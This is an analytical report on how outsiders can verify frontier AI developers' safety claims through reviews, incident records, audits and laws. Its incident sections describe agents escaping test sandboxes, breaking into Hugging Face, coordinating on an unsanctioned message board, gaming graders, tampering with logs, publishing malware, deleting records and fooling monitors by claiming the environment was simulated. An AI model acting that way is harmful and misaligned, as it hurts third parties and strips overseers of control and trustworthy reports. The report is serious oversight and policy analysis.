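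Anthropic's rule excludes reviewers whose success depends "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them. It does not exclude METR, which can test public models and do other research without anyone's permission. If the rule excluded every reviewer who depended heavily on these relationships, Anthropic might have hardly anyone left with enough experience to do the work.

However, an endorsement is useful to a company only if the reviewer might have refused to give it. If a company punished every criticism, people would soon stop believing its reviewers. Anthropic's treatment of METR is encouraging. METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May. Anthropic did not veto the review, and in September it gave METR access to two more models.

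METR has never said publicly that one of Anthropic's models was too dangerous, so nobody knows what the company would do then, or whether the arrangement would survive a real conflict. METR's agreement with three risk reports doesn't show that it is too lenient, because even a reviewer who rejected a quarter of all risk reports would accept three in a row 42 per cent of the time (0.75³).

A veto can distort the public record even if companies rarely use it. Suppose reviewers would reject the conclusions of 20 out of 100 risk reports, and companies block half of those 20 reviews. The public would see 90 reviews, of which 10 (11 per cent) were negative, and would think serious problems were about half as common as they were. Reviewers might also soften their criticism to avoid a veto, which would be harder to detect than a veto itself.

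The damage is smaller if everybody knows that a review has begun. In the example, readers would see 100 announcements and 90 reviews, and could ask what happened to the other ten. Anthropic allowed this when METR reviewed its risk reports, whereas the companies in the Frontier Risk Report could leave without anyone knowing that they had taken part. METR tentatively plans to repeat the Frontier Risk Report exercise in late 2026. If it named the companies at the start, readers could tell if any of them chose to leave.

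## What incidents and security breaches show

Reviewers work mostly with records and arguments that a company has agreed to give them, but an incident can test the company's claims without its agreement. If a developer says that its test environment keeps models off the internet and a model reaches the internet anyway, the claim was false, even if the evidence for it had looked good. An incident that disproves one claim may still be weak evidence about another. For example, if the model's usual safeguards were off during the test, its escape is weak evidence about how well those safeguards work in public use.

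A period without known incidents is much weaker evidence about a company's security than an incident is. Suppose that a company is equally likely to have strong or weak security, and that thieves have a 3 per cent chance of stealing its models in a year if security is strong and a 30 per cent chance if it is weak. Suppose also that the public hears about only one theft in five. A year with no reported theft then raises the probability of strong security from 50 to 51 per cent, while a reported theft cuts it to 9 per cent. Even if the public heard about nine thefts in ten, a year with no reported theft would raise the probability only to 57 per cent.

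### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI had designed the test environment to keep the models off the internet. Its post on long-horizon models had described monitoring meant to catch an agent acting outside its sandbox, but according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, that monitoring was off during the test. The Preparedness Framework's rule on protections before large-scale internal use may not have covered a test.

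The agents reached the internet on 8 July and searched for solutions to the test. They inferred that Hugging Face might host some, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found that they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents took part, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, and they coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had never meant to exist. Most of them already had the correct answer but carried on because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had got it.

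Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It announced the break-in on 16 July but did not know then which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were the attackers until 20 July. By then Hugging Face had been in touch with the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

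OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw that an agent was using the message board and that agents were getting internet access OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the internal software that hosted the message board. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, a day before the agents got back online. The leaders handling the July response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

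OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The full attack was unusual, but OpenAI's timeline shows agents getting round its restrictions in May, June and July. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

OpenAI's testing had not covered what a model does when it gets stuck. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so models had many chances to get stuck. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had also assumed that agents in separate sandboxes would work separately, so it had not prepared for one agent passing its discoveries to hundreds of others.

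OpenAI had protections that might have helped, but it used them for its products and not for this test. When it later ran its automatic review system on records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a new evaluation, adding the harness and instructions OpenAI uses in ChatGPT could reduce the rate at which models attacked the infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence that the public version is safer than the one that escaped. OpenAI later reported a rate of 56 per cent for Sol without its usual safeguards. A hundredfold drop from that rate would still leave about seven attackers among 1,200 agents.

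OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and, by 25 July, had stopped all training and use of the research model. It then restricted internet access, isolated its sandboxes more strictly, tightened control of model weights and put much more computing power into monitoring models' reasoning. It is also centralising its response to incidents, which addresses the failure to connect the warnings in May and June with what staff found in July.

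OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. The investigators found that the agents had worked out within four hours how to cheat on any ExploitGym task, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheat, including by attempting to tamper with logs.

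According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face, but not the earlier warnings or the week it took OpenAI to discover what had happened. The most important question for judging OpenAI's safety practice is why staff who saw the warnings let the tests continue. So far only OpenAI has looked into this, and it says its review is not finished.

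### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic on 10 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), and in a follow-up letter they asked whether it could confirm that there were no other incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, dating from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no others as serious.

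In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in a test environment built by an outside partner had left the connection open, so they did not have to break out.

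Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their surroundings were simulated. It has since withdrawn that judgement. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the record and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model generally continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

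The incidents are strong evidence that Anthropic's audits were not thorough. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 had described alignment risk as low. That rating concerns catastrophes, so it could still be right, but the company admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic also found that the filters on the public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

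Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large security drive that began in April, for which the company reassigned about 150 product engineers. The company concedes that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside partners. Both Anthropic and OpenAI gave less protection to the model versions they tested for danger with the safeguards off than to the versions customers used.

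Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and added a system that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It now asks outside testers to isolate their environments, monitor each run live and confirm that every task has a solution. These rules also apply to government testers, which matters because the UK's AI Security Institute had its own incident with Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, which was then its normal practice. In 9 of its 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

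METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. It has much broader access than the investigators had at OpenAI, because it can read records from outside the period of the incidents and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, but Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it needs. As of early December 2026, METR does not seem to have published any findings, so the detailed public account of these incidents is still Anthropic's.

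### The August risk report

Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report two weeks after it disclosed the first agent incidents. The report's most worrying admission was that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging of suspicious traffic, so nobody reviewing the logs would have noticed.

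This refutes any claim that the filters covered all of the models' users, but it does not show that anybody got dangerous help. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

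The reassurance depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed, and staff could not learn that by reading the ones it flagged. Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges would not help much. If staff read 3,000 and found nothing, one in a thousand could still be dangerous, or 133,000 exchanges in all. Staff could get a better estimate by hiding some known dangerous conversations among the rest and counting how many the model found.

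Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk, but says it makes other undiscovered problems more likely. It also corrected its previous report, which in February had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low without considering the contractor platforms. It now says the risk at that time was low.

In another incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Claude Mythos Preview without filters to block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The report also covers failures in training and monitoring, which Mowshowitz examined in detail. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. In another, training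 had put pressure on models' chains of thought, a problem METR had asked about in 2025.

Recent incidents in cybersecurity tests also led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in this report, even though it believed its arguments probably still supported "very low". This was sensible, since a failure should reduce confidence in the method that didn't predict it. But Anthropic had already used "low" for alignment risk in the Mythos 5 system card, so it may not have been applying the labels very consistently.

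METR later reviewed two parts of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but not the underlying records. METR had much more access for the section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic's rule requiring outside review could have applied.

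### Security levels and known breaches

Claims about security are mostly about protecting model weights from theft. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
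| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses these levels, recommending about SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons and about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The company has not necessarily reached the levels it recommends. Anthropic uses its own scale. It intended its ASL-3 standard, introduced in 2025, to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but not states that specifically targeted the company. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's weight security was still at ASL-3 in August 2026, although by then its models were much more attractive to steal.

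Several companies have had leaks or thefts. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody put them online within about a week. The same year, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and stole details about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public. The New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (Metz, 2024) made the theft public more than a year later. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems.

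None of these cases directly disproves a current claim about model weights. Meta had handed out its weights, the hacker reportedly didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the contractors who obtained Anthropic's API key could use its models but not copy them. But the cases do show that a security level for weights leaves out a lot. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports a case of illicit distillation involving one of its Fable or Mythos-class models.

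Outsiders can rarely confirm a company's security level, partly because companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret and partly because security is difficult to test. If a company hires five experts for a month and they fail to steal the weights, the public gets useful evidence about criminals with similar resources, but learns little about a state that can spend a hundred times as much. A theft by a capable state might also leave no trace, so even the company may not know whether its defences worked.

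Any confirmation would also go out of date. OpenAI warns that small changes to a company's systems often open security gaps by accident, and that agents can now find them very quickly. The RAND levels are also affected, because Nevo and colleagues described attackers partly by the number of people involved, and a small criminal group may soon be able to run a thousand capable agents for a few days. A company that reached SL3 in 2024 could have since fallen below it without changing anything.

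Inviting more outsiders to check developers' safety claims creates some risk, because thieves can target the outsiders instead of the developers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

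### When candour looks like failure

Anthropic's critics have drawn much of their material from the company's own disclosures. When Anthropic published its August report, the OECD's incident monitor listed the publication itself as an incident or hazard (*Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, 2026). The monitor's AI-generated summary attributed the decision not to release an internal model, Model 2, to safety concerns, but the passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says only that Anthropic had no current plans to release it.

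Suppose two companies each have ten serious failures in a year. One finds eight and publishes them all, while the other finds two and publishes one. Judged by published failures, the second company looks eight times safer, although it is less likely to fix its problems. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its safeguards, but this can't mean that the rivals had nothing to report.

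An eleven-month gap in the biological filters is a serious failure whether or not the company discloses it. Anthropic's candour also had limits. It had Mythos 5 check a draft of the report's misalignment section against internal records. The resulting review included the criticisms that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them.

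A fairer way to judge a company is by how it discovered each failure. Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. Anthropic learned about the stolen API key from an outsider, and looked for its agent incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one. Mowshowitz made this objection to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would catch misbehaving models. A company deserves much more credit for disclosing a problem that nobody else could have found, such as the missing filters, than for confirming one that was about to become public.

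### Making incident records comparable

Companies would first need to agree on what to count. Anthropic treats four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company as one incident, while the AI Security Institute's nine runs could count as one incident or nine. The missing biological filters might not count under a definition that requires harm. The simplest solution would be to record near misses separately from harmful events and report the number of runs, number of victims and severity for each.

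The choice of denominator can change the picture even more. These figures all concern agents that acted against real systems during tests:

| What somebody counted | Harmful runs | Records or runs checked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | 6 | About 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |

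Anthropic's rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000 between the two searches because the company added hundreds of millions of records, most of which gave a model no chance to attack anyone. The institute's rate is high because it tested one model, with internet access, on a task that encouraged hacking. A useful denominator would be the number of opportunities for the same kind of failure, such as hours of work by agents with internet access. The number of runs is too crude because runs vary in length, and those in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. For ordinary misuse, the number of conversations would be a better measure.

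Each company should also say how thoroughly it searched for incidents. Anthropic's first search missed an incident that its second one found, and a company that never searched would have reported none. The best evidence would be a detection rate, which a company could estimate by planting simulated incidents in its records and counting how many its staff and monitors detected. If they detected half, readers could estimate the true number of incidents as roughly twice the reported one, provided the planted incidents were about as hard to find as real ones.

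Finally, every company would have to report, including those with the most to hide, because a voluntary system would mostly collect reports from the companies that already publish them. Some laws now require developers to report certain serious incidents. American aviation combines compulsory accident reports with a confidential system, run by NASA, in which pilots can report their own near misses with some protection from penalties. A similar arrangement for AI could have helped in June, when OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving in a test and decided the test could continue.

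## What audits and laws can verify

Even if every company had to report its incidents, somebody outside the company would need to check the reports. In other industries, auditors do this. An auditor is independent of the company and uses its private records to check whether its claims are true and whether its practices meet a stated standard. A test is narrower, because it measures what a model does and may require only access to the model. In a review, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, experts give their opinion on a company's written argument. An auditor may use tests and reviews, but must also compare what the company does with a standard and tell readers how much confidence to place in the result.

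In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine the whole company rather than one model, because a finding can be true of one part and misleading about the rest. A company's main product may be well protected while its staff use a riskier model with wider permissions. The company may loosen a filter or add a tool the week after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions. Good security on the public service is also little evidence that the computers storing the model weights are secure.

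For example, OpenAI's public products had safeguards that its cybersecurity test lacked, so an audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 could have been completely accurate without revealing the risk of the break-in at Hugging Face that July.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which grade an audit by its access and by how little it takes on trust. Their cost estimates are very rough:

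| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on and off, plus some internal documents | Most of what the company tells the auditor |
| 2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, interviews with staff | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
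| 3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, training data, decisions and relevant internal messages | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections of computer chips and unannounced visits | Nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography |

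A level 1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. At level 2, auditors rerun some of the company's own evaluations and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can reveal careless work or a company that reported only its best results. Level 3 should detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. Level 4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company, or a government behind it, is trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that this level may be necessary to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

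They put the best current practice at level 1, and count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits of that kind. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to be practical by the middle of the year. They considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 not yet feasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 if large investments began soon.

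OpenAI's embedded assessments have some features of level 2. Apollo Research is due to spend four months inside the company, which is long enough for level 2, but the auditor also needs to be able to follow a problem from one team to another. If OpenAI has narrowed Apollo's access, as Apollo complains, the extra weeks will not make up for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors, like financial auditors, draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. This rule would be useful here because readers usually can't conclude anything from a refusal at present.

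The first two levels are much better at detecting mistakes than fraud. Suppose a company ran 200 evaluations and 10 were badly flawed. An auditor who reran 20 chosen at random would have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of the flawed ones. If only one was flawed, the chance would be 10 per cent. If the company picked the 20, the chance could be zero. An auditor at level 2 should therefore choose the sample without the company's help, and even then a clean result is weak evidence that the company isn't hiding a single important failure.

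### Following a procedure and reducing a risk

In 2024, Anthropic added a roughly annual third-party review to its policy to check whether the company had kept the policy's main procedural commitments. A reviewer can tell from dated records whether Anthropic published a risk report on time, sent it to the board and gave outside reviewers their copy within a week. These checks are useful because companies do miss their own deadlines, and staff are more likely to keep good records if they know someone will look at them.

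A company can follow a procedure perfectly and still reach a bad conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 case on automated research went through the company's required process, yet METR found the evidence inadequate, partly because of a badly worded survey of 16 employees. A compliance reviewer could have confirmed that the survey took place, that somebody wrote up the results and that the right executives approved the report, but these checks would not have revealed the flaws in the wording.

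A breach of procedure can also have little effect on safety. For example, Anthropic once finished some evaluations three days late, which probably made very little difference.

A substantive audit tests whether the protections reduce the risk. When Anthropic left biological filters off its contractor platforms for eleven months, a procedural auditor might have asked to see the company's policy on filters and the record of their approval. A substantive auditor would have sent a forbidden request through every platform and checked the responses. Substantive audits take more work and technical skill, and their results are more open to dispute, so auditors are constantly tempted to do a procedural audit and describe it as a substantive one.

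### Security certificates and penetration tests

Security audits are the most familiar kind in the technology industry. For a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a company's controls, such as those on access to customer data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is a newer one for managing AI. Anthropic announced its ISO 42001 certification in January 2025.

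These certificates are evidence that the company has assigned responsibilities, keeps records and reviews its risks. They don't certify that its models are safe, or that its security would stop an attack by a capable state. The company also has a large say in which parts of its business the certificate covers. A certificate that covers customer service but not the research computers is no evidence about an experimental model in a test environment. The scope statement describes what is covered, so it is worth checking before the name of the standard.

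In a penetration test, security experts attack the company's systems with its permission. This is closer to a substantive audit, because the testers search for weaknesses that nobody thought to put on a checklist and combine small flaws into a serious attack. But the contract usually limits which systems they may attack, for how long and by what methods. If testers may not bribe employees or tamper with suppliers, the test cannot show that the company would withstand a thief who did both. Passing therefore does not establish that a company meets one of RAND's higher security levels.

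### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any.

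SB 53 also covers models that only staff use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The public doesn't see these summaries, but they give the state some information about models that have no system card yet.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. This makes the ban strongest against claims that were already easiest to check. A company that falsely announced it had completed every required evaluation could be found in violation, because its records would refute the claim. Claiming to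 lead the industry in safety would be much less risky, since the company could defend almost any reading of that claim as reasonable.

Three other sets of rules go further in some respects:

| | Applies from | Main disclosure | Check by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Public framework and model reports; incidents to the state within 15 days | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Public framework; incidents to the state within 72 hours | None required |
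| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Framework and model reports to the regulator | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

New York has opened registration for the companies its law will cover, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois is the first state to require audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Until 2028, no American state will require an independent auditor to examine a frontier developer's private records.

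An annual audit also suits claims about governance much better than claims about particular models. A company's chain of responsibility may change little in a year, but Anthropic released three major models between September and November 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend checking governance once or twice a year, adding reviews after a major release or incident, and monitoring the fastest-changing systems continuously. If the Illinois auditors come only once a year, a clean opinion in January will be poor evidence about a model released in June.

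The European Union's AI Act sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and its *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act by other means. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The code requires developers to assess a wider range of risks than the American laws do. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. Brundage and colleagues compared the rules and found that the code fully covered misuse and unintended behaviour, while the California and New York laws covered them only in part. Neither American law covered emotional dependence on AI or similar social harms.

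Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless they have searched and can't find anyone suitable, or the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. To qualify for the second exception, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference that would increase the risk. This is a sensible way to save effort, and it should stop a company from using a long series of small improvements to avoid a full evaluation. But the benchmarks can't distinguish between two models that both get full marks, even if one is far more dangerous.

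Maximum fines vary widely between California, New York and the EU. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists failing to publish a framework or to report a critical incident among the possible violations. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. The smallest company with the full duties under California's law, SB 53, has annual revenue of about $500 million, or $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

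### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public dispute about SB 53 began five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to apply the protections against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required at that level.

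OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It argued that the extra protections were necessary only when a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI accepted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the model's system card. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

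The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best scores on benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, didn't think the wording was ambiguous.

The objection about timing is strong, because a rule does little to constrain a release if the company can explain what the rule means in the same document that announces the release. The published documents don't show whether OpenAI invented its reading to fit the model or had held it all along. An auditor could probably have found out in an afternoon by asking for the Safety Advisory Group's earlier papers and checking whether anybody had mentioned long-range autonomy before GPT-5.3-Codex reached High.

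The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. No public finding or penalty seems to have followed by early December 2026, so the complaint has not settled whether OpenAI broke the law.

Companies have since separated their legal documents from their voluntary policies, or made the separation clearer. OpenAI did so in May with its Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic says its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense of the words, and it covers California's definition in separate compliance frameworks. A company may well want its voluntary policy to go beyond the law, but the state may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in that policy. A misleading statement about such a promise could still be unlawful.

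### California sues OpenAI

California's first big case came from the Hugging Face incident. In August, attorneys general from several states wrote to OpenAI, criticising it for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California opened an investigation, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued on 16 November.

The lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and its caption does not mention SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by an AI system, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) points out. SB 53 mainly punishes failures to disclose and to follow a framework, so a state that wants a court to order safer testing has a reason to use older laws.

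SB 53's reporting rule may not have covered the incident either. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control or a theft of model weights that causes death or bodily injury, but nobody was physically hurt at Hugging Face. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether the break-in qualified. The injury requirement leaves a serious gap, because a thief could copy a frontier model's weights and the developer might have nothing to report until somebody was injured.

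The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found.

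If the figure of 80 is right, outsiders learned it because a state used its power to demand answers. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the full set of incidents, and of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported that CyberScoop had asked the company for comment on these accusations. A subpoena gives investigators more authority than any voluntary reviewer has, but they may need months in court to use it. They also have to know what to ask for, whereas an auditor already inside the company could have started with the incident log.

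### Trusting and verifying

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the basic design of California's SB 53. Policymakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the power to check. The evidence should then help the state write better rules.

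Much depends on details that California is still working out, such as which companies the law covers, how specific a framework has to be, and how officials sort urgent incident reports from routine ones. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state needs a stronger evaluation system and more information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. A clearer rule about how specific frameworks must be would have prevented most of the dispute over the Midas Project's complaint.

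So far, California has trusted AI companies more than it has verified their claims. Under SB 53, a company chooses its own thresholds, and the law then holds it to them, even if they are weak. An auditor could have certified, for example, that a model met xAI's very lenient 2025 limit on dishonesty. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's requirements to Nolan as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

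### Compulsory checks and regulatory capture

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would require a company to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

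A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave enough time for a level 1 audit. METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports each took between 21 and 69 days. A level 2 audit takes months at least, so it might not finish in time unless the auditors were already at work when the wait began. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the company would therefore make the waiting period considerably more useful.

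David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage, often at the expense of new competitors. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic would find it easier than a small rival to comply with rules that resemble its own practices, and its staff would have a lot of influence over the technical details.

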